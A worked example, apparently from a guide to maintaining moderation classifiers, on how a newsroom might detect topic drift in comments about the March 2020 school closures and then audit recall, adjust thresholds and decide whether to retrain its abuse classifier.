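If retraining takes 40 hours and an outdated model would cause 200 hours of extra moderation, the newsroom should retrain once it thinks a shift is more than 20% likely. The paper advises assuming a higher probability in turbulent periods. But the rule assumes that retraining removes most of the extra moderation, and on the first day of a story there are hardly any labelled comments about it. If a new model would save only 30 of the 200 hours, retraining isn't worth 40 hours even when the shift is certain. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) avoids this mistake by including the model's future performance in the decision.

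### A newsroom in March 2020

Most German states closed their schools on Monday, 16 March 2020. Suppose a site with 10,000 comments a day gets 4,000 about the closures (all figures in this example are invented).

By noon on Monday, a third of the comments contain words that were not in the training data. This shows that the subject is new, which is a reason to start an audit but not to change the classifier. A moderator spends an hour reading 200 random unflagged comments on the story and finds 12 abusive ones. On a normal day there would be four or five, and 12 or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The editor can't tell yet whether recall has fallen or abuse has become more common. Either way, more abuse is getting through, so from Monday afternoon a moderator reviews every comment on the closures before it is published.

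Reading 4,000 comments a day at 18 seconds each takes 20 hours, and the moderators have 12, which justifies closing comments under some articles to bring the total down to about 2,400 a day. The alternative is to read only the comments the classifier scores highest. In HateDay, reviewing the top 10% of tweets would have caught between 70% and 90% of the hate in most samples, while reviewing the top 1% would have caught only 20% to 40%. But those figures come from an ordinary day, and the editor has good reason to distrust the classifier's ranking on Monday.

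By Friday, 20 March, the moderators have labelled every comment under the open articles, including those the classifier would have passed. Other reviewers check a random 1,500 without seeing the decisions or the scores. They find 150 abusive comments, and the classifier had flagged 81 of them. Recall on the story is 54%, plus or minus eight points, compared with the usual 70%.

The editor first has to rule out a change in the moderators' standards, so the reviewers also relabel 200 comments from February. Their decisions match the old ones about as often as usual. If they had rejected many comments that the newspaper used to allow, the fix would have been to clarify the rule and relabel the training data.

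The next step depends on the scores of the 69 missed comments. If 40 of them scored between 0.3 and 0.5, lowering the threshold to 0.3 would raise recall to 81%. If that also doubled the false positive rate to 20%, the classifier would flag about 630 of the 2,400 daily comments. Moderators could read those in just over three hours and would no longer need to read the rest. The 81% is slightly optimistic because the editor chose the threshold using the same comments, so it should be checked in Saturday's audit. If most of the missed comments scored below 0.1, a threshold low enough to catch them would flag nearly everything, and moderators would have to keep reading every comment while the newsroom prepares to retrain the classifier.

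Suppose that is what happened, and by Monday, 6 April, the newsroom has three weeks of labels on the story. It rechecks the hasty decisions from the first week, trains a new model on comments up to 29 March, and tests both models on 1,500 random comments from the following week. It sets the thresholds so that both models flag the same number of comments. The old model catches 83 of the 150 abusive comments and the new one catches 97. The new model catches 17 that the old one missed and misses three that the old one caught, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The 150 abusive comments are enough because both models classify the same ones, whereas detecting a nine-point difference between two periods would take more than 400 in each. If the new model also does at least as well on comments about other subjects, the newsroom should replace the old one.
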